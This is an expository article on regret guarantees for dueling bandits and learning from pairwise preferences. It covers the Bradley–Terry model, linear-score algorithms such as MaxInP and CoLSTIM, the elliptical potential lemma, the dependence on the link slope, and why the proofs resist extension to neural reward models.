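# Regret guarantees for neural preference and reward models in online learning

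## Learning from comparisons and the meaning of regret

A dueling bandit is an online learning problem in which a program repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one a person prefers. "Bandit" is an old nickname for a slot machine. In the ordinary bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and each coin spent testing a poor machine could have gone into the best one. The gambler sees how much each machine pays when he plays it, while the program in a dueling bandit sees only which option wins each comparison.

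Learning from comparisons comes up in practice because people often find it easier to compare options than to rate them. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, was motivated by search engines. An engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page, and the user's clicks then show which method they preferred, but don't give a numerical rating of the page. Developers now use the same kind of data to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a neural network learns a score from their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

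Regret is the total loss a learner incurs while it is still finding out what people like. If an option's quality is a linear function of known features, regret provably grows like the square root of the number of rounds. The known proofs need special conditions when a deep neural network computes the quality, and much of the difficulty is in working out what those conditions mean.

### Scores and the Bradley–Terry model

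A system that answers questions can learn from users' comparisons. In each of $T$ rounds, a user asks a question, the system shows two candidate answers, and the user picks the one they like better. The learner is the part of the system that chooses which two answers to show. A vector $x$ describes a question and one possible answer, and an unknown *score function* $f$ gives each $x$ a number, higher for better answers. Papers also call $f$ the reward or the utility.

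To learn $f$ from votes, the learner needs some link between scores and votes. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a user prefers $x$ to $x'$ depends on the difference of their scores:

$$P(x \text{ beats } x') = \sigma\big(f(x)-f(x')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Suppose that for one question answer A has score 1, answer B has 0.6 and answer C has 0. Users then pick A over B about 60% of the time, B over C about 65% and A over C about 73%. Adding 5 to all three scores would not change these percentages, so comparisons can determine a score function only up to an additive constant.

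Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out one set of assumptions about people that yields the formula. Every answer has a fixed true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks whichever answer comes out higher, and across annotators the difference between two such biases follows a standard logistic distribution. On this reading the 40% who choose B over A have different tastes; they haven't made a mistake. (The same formula also follows if the noise sits in the contest and the scores are exact.)

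The model rules out cyclic preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, because no score function can produce them. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that raw preferences can contain such cycles. When they do, it is unclear which answer counts as the best.

The slope of the sigmoid is 1/4 where two scores are equal and falls as they move apart, to about 0.10 at a difference of 2 and about 0.00005 at a difference of 10. Where the slope is this small, a large change in the scores barely changes the share of votes, so the votes carry little information about the scores. The smallest slope over all the score differences that can occur is called the *link slope*, written $\kappa$, and a factor of $1/\kappa$ appears in many regret bounds.

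### Two ways to count the loss

Regret is the score the learner gives up by not always showing the best answer. Since it shows two answers per round, there is more than one way to count. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, use two definitions. With $x^*_t$ for the best answer available in round $t$, and $x_{t,1}$ and $x_{t,2}$ for the two on display, they are

$$r^{\text{avg}}_t = f(x^*_t)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x_{t,1})+f(x_{t,2})\big), \qquad r^{\text{weak}}_t = f(x^*_t)-\max\{f(x_{t,1}),\,f(x_{t,2})\}.$$

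If the learner shows B and C, the average regret is $1-(0.6+0)/2=0.7$ and the weak regret is $1-0.6=0.4$. The other pairs have the following regrets.

| Pair on display | Chance the first wins | Average regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 60% | 0.2 | 0 |
| A and C | 73% | 0.5 | 0 |
| B and B | 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B and C | 65% | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Weak regret suits a user who reads both answers and keeps the better one. Average regret suits a user who ends up with either answer at random, or who resents having to read the worse one. Average regret is zero only when the learner compares the best answer with itself. Each copy then wins with probability 1/2 whatever the scores are, so the learner gets no information about the scores from that round.

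Weak regret never exceeds average regret, and it can be far smaller. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) gives an algorithm whose total weak regret stays below a constant however long it runs. For the version of regret that counts both options, the paper claims only the best possible growth rate in $T$.

Yue and colleagues use "strong regret" for the sum of the two gaps, which is twice the average, while Busa-Fekete and colleagues use it for the larger of the two. Both groups measure each gap in votes rather than in score, as the chance that the best answer beats the displayed one, minus one half. For answer B that gives about 0.10 instead of 0.4. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap in votes lies between $\kappa$ and 1/4 times the gap in score, so a bound in one unit converts into a bound in the other, with a loss that depends on $\kappa$.

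### Why regret must grow more slowly than T

Regret adds up over rounds and never goes down. A learner that showed B and C in every round would have an average regret of $0.7T$. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, each round adds at most 2, so a bound of $2T$ holds for every algorithm, including one that always shows the worst answer twice. A guarantee is informative only if it grows more slowly than $T$, because then the regret per round goes to zero. With a total regret of $\sqrt{T}$, the regret per round is 0.1 after a hundred rounds, 0.01 after ten thousand and 0.001 after a million.

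Under sublinear regret, bad rounds become rare but need not end. Verma and colleagues take sublinear regret to mean that the learner will eventually show only the best answer, which is slightly too strong. For example, a learner could show C twice in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later perfect square, and A twice in all other rounds. Its regret would be about $\sqrt{T}$, yet it would never stop showing C.

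The factor multiplying the square root also matters. A bound of $c\sqrt{T}$ beats the trivial one only once $T$ is large compared with $c^2$. If $c$ grows with $T$, the bound may be no better than linear despite the $\sqrt{T}$. This is a concern for neural networks because $c$ often includes a measure of complexity that depends on all the options that came up over the $T$ rounds.

### Realizability

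A learner cannot search every possible score function, so it searches a class of them, such as all linear functions of some features or all networks of a certain size. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true score function belongs to that class. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) make it their standing assumption in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* for problems with contexts, meaning information that arrives before each choice, such as the user's question.

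Without it, the learner can keep choosing the wrong answer. Suppose it describes each answer by length alone, and C is short, A is medium and B is long. Their true scores are 0, 1 and 0.6, so the score rises and then falls with length. A linear function of length that isn't flat either always rises or always falls, so it is highest at B or C, never at A. A learner that fits such a function and shows the answer with the highest fitted score will lose at least 0.4 in every round, however many votes it collects.

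A richer function class makes realizability more plausible, which is why neural networks are attractive. But more functions also remain consistent with any given set of comparisons, so the learner needs more data to tell them apart.

### Why the learner has to explore

When the dataset is fixed in advance, choosing the function that fits it best is a good strategy. For a finite class, Foster and Rakhlin show that the chosen function's prediction error shrinks as examples accumulate, at a rate that depends on the number of functions only through its logarithm. In online learning, however, the learner's own choices determine which data it gets.

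Their example of this failure uses numerical rewards and two options. Option 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Option 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. A greedy learner tries each option once and from then on plays whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, option 2 gives 0 on its single trial. The learner then plays option 1 forever and loses 1/4 per round on average, so its expected regret is at least $T/16$. If the learner could see both rewards in every round, its estimates would soon become accurate and the greedy rule would work well.

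The same failure can occur with comparisons. Suppose a learner compares A, the better option, with B once. B wins about 40% of the time, and if the learner then commits to B by comparing it only with itself, it can't discover its error. Each such round adds 0.4 to the regret, so the expected regret is about $0.16T$.

When there are only a few options, the remedy is to keep comparing them until the evidence is strong. The algorithm of Yue and colleagues compares a current champion with each remaining challenger in turn, drops any challenger that is clearly worse, and makes any challenger that is clearly better the new champion. Its expected regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$, but in proportion to the number of options. For written answers that number is enormous, and the same question may never come up twice. The learner therefore has to use a vote on one pair of answers to learn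 something about answers it has never shown, which it does through the score function.

### Optimism and Thompson sampling

*Optimism*, or the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, uses error bars to direct exploration. For every option, the learner keeps an estimated score and a *confidence width*, a proven bound on how far the estimate can be from the truth. It plays the option whose score could be highest. If A's estimate is 0.5 with a width of 0.6, and B's is 0.7 with a width of 0.1, then A's score could be as high as 1.1 and B's at most 0.8, so the learner plays A. It loses little if A is good, and if A is bad, the error bar on A shrinks, so the mistake cannot recur many times. The regret of a round is at most the distance between the top and bottom of the chosen option's interval, here 1.2, so total regret is at most the sum of these distances over the options the learner chose. A regret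 bound therefore follows from proving that this sum grows slowly. In a dueling bandit, the confidence width applies to the difference between two scores, since votes depend only on such differences. In the method of Verma and colleagues, the learner shows its current favourite as one answer and, as the other, the answer that could outscore the favourite by the most.

*Thompson sampling* uses randomness in place of error bars. The learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible score functions, and updates it as data arrive. In each round it draws one score function from the updated distribution and plays the option that scores highest under it. It therefore plays each option with the probability that the option is best, given the evidence so far. An option with a poor estimate but little data behind it is still played occasionally, and less often as the evidence against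 it accumulates. For $K$ options with numerical rewards, Foster and Rakhlin prove a regret of at most $\sqrt{KT\log K}$ on average over the prior. Updating an exact distribution over neural networks is rarely feasible, so the version in *Neural Dueling Bandits* instead draws a random lead over the favourite for each candidate answer. The draw comes from a bell curve centred on the network's estimate, with a spread proportional to the confidence width.

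### A neural score and how it learns from votes

A feedforward ReLU network computes a score in layers. It multiplies the input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights, replaces every negative entry of the result with zero, multiplies by the next matrix, and so on until the last matrix leaves a single number:

$$h(x;\theta) = W_L\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{L-1}\cdots \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $L$ is the number of layers, and the *width* $m$ is the number of units in each hidden layer. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, sets negative entries to zero. Without it, the matrices would multiply into a single matrix, and the network would be a linear function of $x$.

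Training adjusts $\theta$ so that the network gives high probability to the votes that users actually cast. Write $w_s$ for the answer that won in round $s$ and $l_s$ for the one that lost. The *logistic loss*, which papers also call cross-entropy, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{s}\log\sigma\big(h(w_s;\theta)-h(l_s;\theta)\big).$$

A vote adds 0.51 to the loss if the network scores the winner 0.4 above the loser, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 0.91 if it scores the winner 0.4 below the loser. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that lower the total loss. Each vote pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, more strongly the lower the probability the network gave that vote. Verma and colleagues retrain on all past votes at the start of each round and add a penalty on the distance between $\theta$ and its random starting value. RLHF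 reward models use the same loss, usually on a fixed collection of comparisons.

### What a guarantee has to establish

Proving a regret bound for such a learner requires knowing that its model class can represent the true score, that training finds a good fit within the class, and that exploration reduces the remaining error. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The learner that judged answers by length failed the first condition, because no straight line could represent the true score, however well the learner fitted it or however long it explored.

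Unlike the logistic loss of a linear score, that of a deep network can have false minima, so gradient descent may stop at weights that fit the votes worse than other weights in the same network would. Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that training reaches the global minimum, so they include the shortfall as a separate term. Their theorem for a fixed dataset holds only if that term is below a limit that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The theorem does not show that gradient descent meets this limit.

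Exploration can fail even when the class contains the truth and the fit is perfect. Foster and Rakhlin describe a class, again with numerical rewards, on which optimism does badly. There are $N$ questions, each with a good answer worth 1/2 and a bad answer worth 0. The class holds the true score function and $N$ rivals. Rival $i$ agrees with the truth except on question $i$, where it scores the bad answer 1 and the good one 0. When question $i$ first comes up, no earlier reward rules out rival $i$, so the optimistic learner tries the bad answer and loses 1/2. Over all $N$ questions it loses $N/2$, although the true function fits all the data exactly from the start. Linear scores limit how long this can go on, because with $d$ features a new answer can differ from the old ones in only $d$ independent directions.

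## Linear scores and the proof that works

A linear score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, $f(x)=\theta^{*\top}x$. The learner knows the $d$ features of every answer and has to find the $d$ weights in $\theta^*$. Suppose each answer has two features, accuracy and clarity, and the true weights are 0.8 and 0.6. An answer with features (0.8, 0.6) scores 1, one with features (0, 1) scores 0.6, and an accurate but muddled one with features (0.6, −0.8) scores 0. These can serve as answers A, B and C from the earlier examples.

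With linear scores, the score difference behind a vote is $\theta^{*\top}z$ with $z=x-x'$, so finding the weights is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. A vote between A and B gives information about the weights along the direction (0.8, −0.4), which helps predict votes on every other pair of answers whose features differ in that direction, including answers the learner has never shown.

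Algorithms for such regressions already existed for generalised linear bandits, in which the learner picks a vector $z$ and receives a reward with mean $\sigma(\theta^{*\top}z)$. Saha (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, points out that dueling bandits can't use them unchanged. These algorithms look for the $z$ with the highest reward, so they would end up showing the best answer against the worst, the pair with the most lopsided vote, and their regret would grow linearly in $T$. Dueling bandits can keep the regression but need a new rule for choosing the pair.

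### The link slope in numbers

All of the early bounds contain a factor $1/\kappa$, the inverse of the link slope. The slope of the sigmoid at a score difference $u$, as *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) writes it out, is

$$\sigma'(u)=\frac{1}{2+e^{u}+e^{-u}}.$$

If the feature vectors and $\theta^*$ all have length at most 1, as in Saha's paper, two scores differ by at most 2 and $1/\kappa$ is about 9.5. If scores can differ by 10, $1/\kappa$ is about 22,000. (Some papers write $\kappa$ for the inverse of the slope. Here it is always the slope itself.)

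### Algorithms and upper bounds

Saha's first algorithm, MaxInP (for "maximum informative pair"), starts with $t_0$ rounds of random pairs. After that it fits the weights in each round, keeps the answers that could still be the best given the error bars, and shows the two whose score difference is the most uncertain. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, its total average regret satisfies

$$R_T \le t_0+\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac d2\log\Big(1+\frac{2T}{d}\Big)+\log\frac1\delta}\;\sqrt{2dT\log\frac{4t_0+T}{d}},$$

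which is $d\sqrt T/\kappa$ up to logarithms.

Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, keep the linear score but allow links other than the sigmoid. Any known curve that turns score differences into winning chances works if it is symmetric and smooth and has a slope bounded away from zero. One example is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which the noise in people's judgements follows a bell curve. Their algorithm, CoLSTIM, adds random noise to each estimated score in proportion to its uncertainty, then shows the answer with the highest resulting score. The second answer is the one that could outscore the first by the most. The theorem still holds when this added noise is arbitrarily small, because the choice of the second answer already provides the exploration.

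Both papers also have a version that works in stages. The table leaves out logarithms in $T$ and a factor $1/\kappa$ that all four bounds share. $K$ is the number of answers available in each round.

| Algorithm | Source | Regret | Condition on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | Saha | $d\sqrt T$ | Random draws from one distribution that varies in every direction |
| Sta'D (staged) | Saha | $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ | Same as for MaxInP |
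| CoLSTIM | Bengs and colleagues | $d\sqrt T$ | The answers in each round span all $d$ directions |
| Sup-CoLSTIM (staged) | Bengs and colleagues | $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ | Same as for CoLSTIM |

The staged algorithms improve the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$ when $K$ is small. They sort past comparisons into groups so that the votes within a group are statistically independent. This allows a separate, tighter error bar for each pair of available answers, whereas MaxInP uses error bars that hold for every direction in $d$-dimensional space at once. Bengs and colleagues state a rate of $\sqrt{dT}$ for CoLSTIM itself in their abstract, but their proof of that rate also requires comparisons to keep accumulating in every direction.

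The conditions in the last column mainly ensure that the random opening rounds work. If some feature never varied between answers, the learner could not estimate its weight from any number of random pairs. In the related problem where people vote yes or no on a single option, *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) drops the condition and keeps the $\sqrt{dT}$ rate. Its bound has a factor of $1/\kappa$ in the main term and $1/\kappa^{2.5}$ in a term that does not grow with $T$.

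Simulations haven't settled which selection rule is best. In Saha's own runs, with 10 features and 50 answers, MaxInP beat several older methods. In runs of the same size by Bengs and colleagues, MaxInP did only slightly better than picking pairs at random, and CoLSTIM did much better than MaxInP. Bengs and colleagues had to choose MaxInP's settings because Saha's paper doesn't report them, which may explain some of the disagreement.

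### Lower bounds

Saha proves that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{dT}$ on every problem once $T\ge d^2$. The proof shows how a player of the ordinary linear bandit, where rewards are numbers, can use a dueling algorithm. Whenever the algorithm proposes a pair, the player tries both options in turn and reports back which gave the higher reward. If the noise in the rewards follows a Gumbel distribution, the difference of two noises is logistic, so these reports follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The regret of $2T$ rounds of the linear bandit is then twice the regret of $T$ duels. A dueling algorithm that beat $\sqrt{dT}$ would therefore also beat the known limit for linear bandits.

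Bengs and colleagues prove lower bounds directly, and the bounds are stronger because they hold even for weak regret, which counts only the better of the two answers. The bound is $\sqrt{dT}$ if feature vectors have length at most 1, and $d\sqrt T$ if each feature only has to lie between −1 and 1. So there are linear problems on which switching to weak regret doesn't improve the rate. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* obtains constant weak regret for a fixed list of options, which is compatible with these bounds because the constant depends on how clearly the best option wins, and that margin can be tiny in a worst-case problem.

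The lower bound of $d\sqrt T$ is consistent with the upper bound of $\sqrt{dT\log K}$. The lower bound comes from problems where the number of answers $K$ is exponential in $d$, so $\log K$ is of order $d$ and the upper bound is also of order $d\sqrt T$.

### Finding the weights

The proof of the $d\sqrt T$ bound has four steps, and each of them uses a different property of linear scores.

The learner first has to find the weights that best fit the votes. The logistic loss of a single vote is convex in $\theta^\top z$, which is linear in $\theta$, so the loss is also convex in $\theta$. A sum of convex functions is convex, so gradient descent on the total loss can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. This argument fails for a neural score because the network's output is nonlinear in its weights, and its curvature can be positive or negative.

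Convexity doesn't guarantee a single best fit. If the comparisons so far leave some direction untested, the loss is flat in that direction, and if some set of weights predicts every vote correctly, the loss keeps falling as those weights are scaled up. Saha and Bengs and colleagues rely on the random opening rounds to get a unique solution. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, instead add a penalty on the squared length of $\theta$. The loss then has exactly one minimum from the first round on, whatever the votes, so the opening rounds are unnecessary. They also found and repaired a gap in earlier papers' argument for the unpenalised fit.

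### An ellipsoid around the truth

The next step is to bound the distance between the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ and the true ones. Write $z_s$ for the feature difference in round $s$ and $\varepsilon_s$ for the noise in the vote, which is 1 or 0 for a win or a loss of the first answer, minus the true chance of a win. The gradient of the loss is zero at the minimum, so, leaving the penalty aside,

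$$\sum_s\big(\sigma(\hat\theta^\top z_s)-\sigma(\theta^{*\top}z_s)\big)z_s=\sum_s\varepsilon_s z_s .$$

The right-hand side is a sum of zero-mean noise terms, and it stays small with high probability even though the learner chose each pair in response to earlier votes. On the left-hand side, the slope of the sigmoid is at least $\kappa$, so an error in $\hat\theta$ produces a discrepancy of at least $\kappa$ times its size. Dividing by $\kappa$ bounds the error, which is how $1/\kappa$ enters the regret.

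The error has to be measured separately in each direction, since the learner knows more about some directions than others. The matrix $V_t=I+\sum_{s<t}z_sz_s^\top$ keeps the tally. (The identity matrix $I$ comes from the penalty, here with strength 1.) With high probability the true weights satisfy

$$(\theta^*-\hat\theta)^\top V_t\,(\theta^*-\hat\theta)\le\beta^2,$$

where $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt{d\log t}/\kappa$. The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid centred on $\hat\theta$, narrow in the directions that the learner has tested often. It follows that the estimated score difference of any pair is off by at most

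$$\beta\,w_t(z),\qquad w_t(z)=\sqrt{z^\top V_t^{-1}z}.$$

This product is the confidence width, and $w_t(z)$ can be called the relative width. For example, after 99 votes on one feature difference of length 1, the relative width is 0.1 in that direction and still 1 in a perpendicular direction.

The proof uses the fact that a linear score $\theta^\top z$ has the same derivative, $z$, at every value of the weights $\theta$. A single matrix therefore describes the information the votes provide about $\theta$, whatever its true value. A network's derivatives depend on its current weights, so a matrix computed at the estimated weights may be wrong at the true weights.

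### From regret to width

MaxInP counts an answer as promising if no rival certainly outscores it. The best answer $x^*$ is promising whenever the ellipsoid contains the true weights. The supplement to *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* uses this fact to bound the regret of a round. Let $x$ and $y$ be the answers on display. Since $x$ is promising, the estimated lead of $x^*$ over it is at most $\beta w_t(x^*-x)$. The estimate can be off by at most the same amount, so the true lead is at most $2\beta w_t(x^*-x)$. Since $x^*$ and $x$ are both promising and the learner chose the most uncertain promising pair, $w_t(x^*-x)\le w_t(x-y)$. The same argument applies to $y$. The average regret of the round is therefore at most $2\beta w_t(x-y)$, so a round can have large regret only if its comparison is also informative.

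Optimism of this kind doesn't depend on linearity. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) proves a similar inequality for any class of score functions, defining the width as the largest disagreement between functions that still fit the votes. Linearity adds a formula for the width, since the maximum of a linear function over an ellipsoid is known exactly. For a class of networks, finding the largest disagreement is a hard optimisation problem.

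### Adding up the widths

It remains to show that the relative widths can't stay large for long. This is the *elliptical potential lemma*, which Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020), in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, describe as a key component of the regret analysis of linear bandits. The proof is short, and *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) gives a version of it. Rescale the feature differences so that none is longer than 1, and write $w_t$ for the relative width of the pair in round $t$. Adding a comparison to the matrix multiplies its determinant by $1+w_t^2$, so after $T$ rounds

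$$\det V_{T+1}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+w_t^2).$$

The volume of the ellipsoid shrinks as the determinant grows, so an uncertain comparison cuts away a large part of it. No squared relative width exceeds 1, and $u\le2\ln(1+u)$ for $u$ between 0 and 1, so the sum of the squares is at most $2\ln\det V_{T+1}$. The determinant is the product of $d$ eigenvalues, which add up to at most $d+T$. Their product is largest when they are all equal, which gives

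$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t^2\le2d\ln\Big(1+\frac Td\Big).$$

Linearity enters through the $d$. The matrix has only $d$ directions in which to grow, so later comparisons must largely repeat earlier ones.

For $d=5$ and $T=10{,}000$ the bound is $10\ln 2001$, or about 76. The mean square is therefore at most 0.0076, and the mean relative width at most 0.087. Without the lemma, we could bound the sum only by 10,000, since each of its 10,000 terms is at most 1.

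The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of the widths by $\sqrt{2dT\ln(1+T/d)}$. Multiplying by $2\beta$ gives a total regret bound of order $d\sqrt T/\kappa$. One factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from the size of the ellipsoid and the other from the lemma. All four steps work for any features fixed in advance, including those a frozen network computes, which is one reason theorists often prove the linear case instead of the neural one.

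Saha's bound for MaxInP establishes a growth rate, but it can exceed the largest possible regret. With $d=5$, $T=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and $1/\kappa=9.5$, its main term is about 40,000, while scores between −1 and 1 limit regret to $2T=20{,}000$. The main term drops below this trivial bound of $2T$ only after about 60,000 rounds. Saha's own $\kappa$ can be much smaller, because it also covers all weights within a distance of 1 from the true ones. Score differences can then reach 4, which raises $1/\kappa$ to about 57 and moves the crossover to about 4.2 million rounds.

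### Weakening the dependence on κ

Di and colleagues replace the number of rounds in the main term with the total variance of the votes, which gives $(d/\kappa)\sqrt{\sum_t v_t}$, where $v_t$ is the variance of the vote in round $t$. Under Bradley–Terry, the variance of a vote equals the slope of the sigmoid at that score difference. If every vote were as lopsided as possible, the variance would be $\kappa$ throughout and the main term would be $d\sqrt{T/\kappa}$. With scores that can differ by 10, the penalty would fall from a factor of 22,000 to about 150. Lopsided votes still make the bound worse, even though they have little variance and should make the problem easier.

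Di and colleagues illustrate their result with noiseless votes, for which they give a regret of order $d$. This case doesn't strictly follow from their theorem. The theorem assumes a smooth link with a slope bounded away from zero, but noiseless votes require a link that jumps from 0 to 1.

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) reaches regret of $d\sqrt T$ with Thompson sampling. In each round the learner draws two weight vectors independently and shows the best answer under each. The "feel-good" part is a bonus in the distribution it draws from, which favours weights under which some answer would score far above the ones shown in past rounds. The algorithm doesn't compute a confidence width for each pair, so it can handle an infinite set of answers. Li and colleagues call the rate nearly optimal. The matching lower bound of $d\sqrt T$ is by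 Bengs and colleagues, though the paper credits it to Saha, whose theorem gives only $\sqrt{dT}$. According to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, the algorithm's regret still contains the full factor $1/\kappa$.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues themselves move $\kappa$ out of the main term. For linear scores, the regret of their algorithm GINOP is, up to logarithms,

$$d\sqrt T+\frac{d^3}{\kappa}.$$

A small slope matters only while the learner compares answers with very different scores. If two answers' scores differ by $u$, at least one is worse than the best by $u$ or more, so the round's average regret is at least $u/2$. A learner with low regret therefore can't often compare answers whose scores differ widely. Most of its comparisons are between answers with nearly equal scores, where the slope is close to its maximum of 1/4. GINOP picks the pair that maximises the sum of the two estimated scores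 plus the confidence width of their difference, a rule that Di and colleagues had also used in part of their algorithm.

The gain is large when scores are far apart. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then for $d=5$ and scores that can differ by 10, the older bound $d\sqrt T/\kappa$ drops below $T$ after about 12 billion rounds, and the new one after about 2.8 million. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons can be as efficient as learning from numerical rewards. Their conclusion is fair for the long-run rate, but 2.8 million rounds is a long start-up period for a problem with five features.

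*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) credits an earlier algorithm, by Di and colleagues (2025), with keeping $\kappa$ out of the main term for linear scores. The algorithm weights each comparison in the matrix by the slope at that comparison's estimated score difference. This approach goes back to logistic bandits, where people vote on one option at a time. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) traces its development from a 2010 bound with the full factor $1/\kappa$ to a 2021 lower bound that involves only the slope at the best option. In a dueling bandit, the best pair is the best answer compared with itself, so the score difference is zero and that slope is always 1/4.

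### Counting a network's parameters

None of these improvements removes the factor $d$. Suppose a network has a million parameters, and suppose, generously, that it behaves like a linear score with a million features. For $T=10{,}000$ the lemma then gives

$$2\cdot10^6\cdot\ln(1.01)\approx19{,}900,$$

which is more than the trivial bound of 10,000.

A sharper lemma wouldn't help, because a space with a million dimensions has room for 10,000 perpendicular feature differences. When the differences are perpendicular, no comparison gives information about the next one, every relative width stays at 1, and the trivial bound is exact. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) quotes a version of the lemma from Carpentier and colleagues that avoids the factor 2 by measuring each width after adding the new comparison to the matrix. That version bounds the sum of the widths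 by about 9,975, but widths measured this way can't exceed 0.71 each, so their sum is at most 7,071 anyway.

With $d = 10^6$, the lemma improves on the trivial bound only once $T$ exceeds about $2.5d$, or 2.5 million rounds. The regret bound has a second factor of $\sqrt d$, from the ellipsoid, and $d\sqrt T$ is smaller than $T$ only when $T$ exceeds $d^2$, or a trillion rounds. Setting $d$ to a network's parameter count therefore gives no useful guarantee.

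The parameter count only enters in the last line of the lemma's proof, however, where $d$ equal eigenvalues stand in for the real ones. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) stops before that line and bounds the sum of squared widths, again measured after each update, by

$$\ln\det(I+K_T),$$

for a penalty of strength 1. Here $K_T$ is a $T\times T$ table of the inner products between the feature differences that actually came up. If these mostly point in a few directions, the log-determinant can be small even with a million features, and the effective dimension in regret bounds for wide networks is a quantity of this kind.

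## A single ReLU neuron and the cost of exploration

A network doesn't have to be large for regret guarantees to fail. The smallest possible network is a single ReLU neuron with score

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta^\top x+b).$$

A single ReLU neuron has $d+1$ parameters, one more than a linear score on the same features. The extra parameter, $b$, is the *bias*. When $b$ is negative, the score stays at zero until $\theta^\top x$ exceeds the threshold $-b$. If the threshold is high, nearly every option scores zero, and the learner may need a number of rounds exponential in $d$ to find one that doesn't.

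A regret bound can be bad because the problem is hard for every algorithm, because the algorithm explores badly, or because the proof overestimates the regret of an algorithm that explores well. All three happen with nonlinear scores, and papers often use the eluder dimension to discuss all of them.

### The eluder dimension

For linear scores, the elliptical potential lemma limits how often a new comparison can surprise the learner. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, extends this idea to any class of functions. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use the following version. Take a class $\mathcal F$, a true function $f^*$ in it and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Look for a sequence of options $x_1,\dots,x_m$ such that for every $i$ some function $f_i$ in the class satisfies

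$$|f_i(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|>\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(x_j)-f^*(x_j)\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2 .$$

So $f_i$ fits $f^*$ on all the earlier options but is wrong about the next one. The eluder dimension $E_\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest such sequence, maximized over $f^*$ and over all tolerances of at least $\varepsilon$. For comparisons, the same definition applies to score differences. Bounds for RLHF with general reward classes use similar quantities.

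Foster and Rakhlin give the corresponding regret bound for an optimistic algorithm. With numerical rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite class, its regret is, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant, at most

$$\sqrt{E_\varepsilon\,T\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}+\varepsilon T$$

for the best choice of $\varepsilon$.

The proof counts the rounds with large errors. The algorithm keeps only functions whose total squared disagreement with the truth on past options is at most some $\beta^2$, of order $\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$. Consider the rounds in which the function it acts on is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ about the option it plays. Sort the options played in these rounds into groups, adding each new option to a group on which that round's function has total squared error at most $\varepsilon^2$. If there are more than $\beta^2/\varepsilon^2$ groups, at least one must qualify,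 since otherwise the total squared disagreement would exceed $\beta^2$. Each group is then a sequence of the kind in the definition, so it holds at most $E_\varepsilon$ options. Errors above $\varepsilon$ therefore occur in at most about $(\beta^2/\varepsilon^2+1)E_\varepsilon$ rounds, and summing over error sizes gives the square root of $T$ in the regret bound.

For linear scores with weights of length at most $R$, the eluder dimension is of order $d\log(R/\varepsilon)$, and Li and colleagues include a proof that this can't be improved. Rounding the weights to a fine grid makes the class finite, with $\log|\mathcal F|$ also of order $d$, so the regret bound is again $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. Passing the linear score through a link with slopes between $\mu$ and $L$ multiplies the bound on the eluder dimension by $(L/\mu)^2$, which is about 30 million for a sigmoid with inputs up to 10.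 Li and colleagues didn't know whether this factor was necessary.

A small eluder dimension doesn't require a linear score, however. A parity function takes $d$ entries, each 1 or −1, and multiplies some subset of them together. Writing all parities as an increasing function of a linear score takes a number of features exponential in $d$. Their eluder dimension is still at most $d$, because parities are linear in arithmetic modulo 2, so a parity's values on earlier inputs determine its value on a new input unless the new input is linearly independent of them in that arithmetic. The ReLU neuron shows the opposite pattern, with a linear score in few features but a large eluder dimension.

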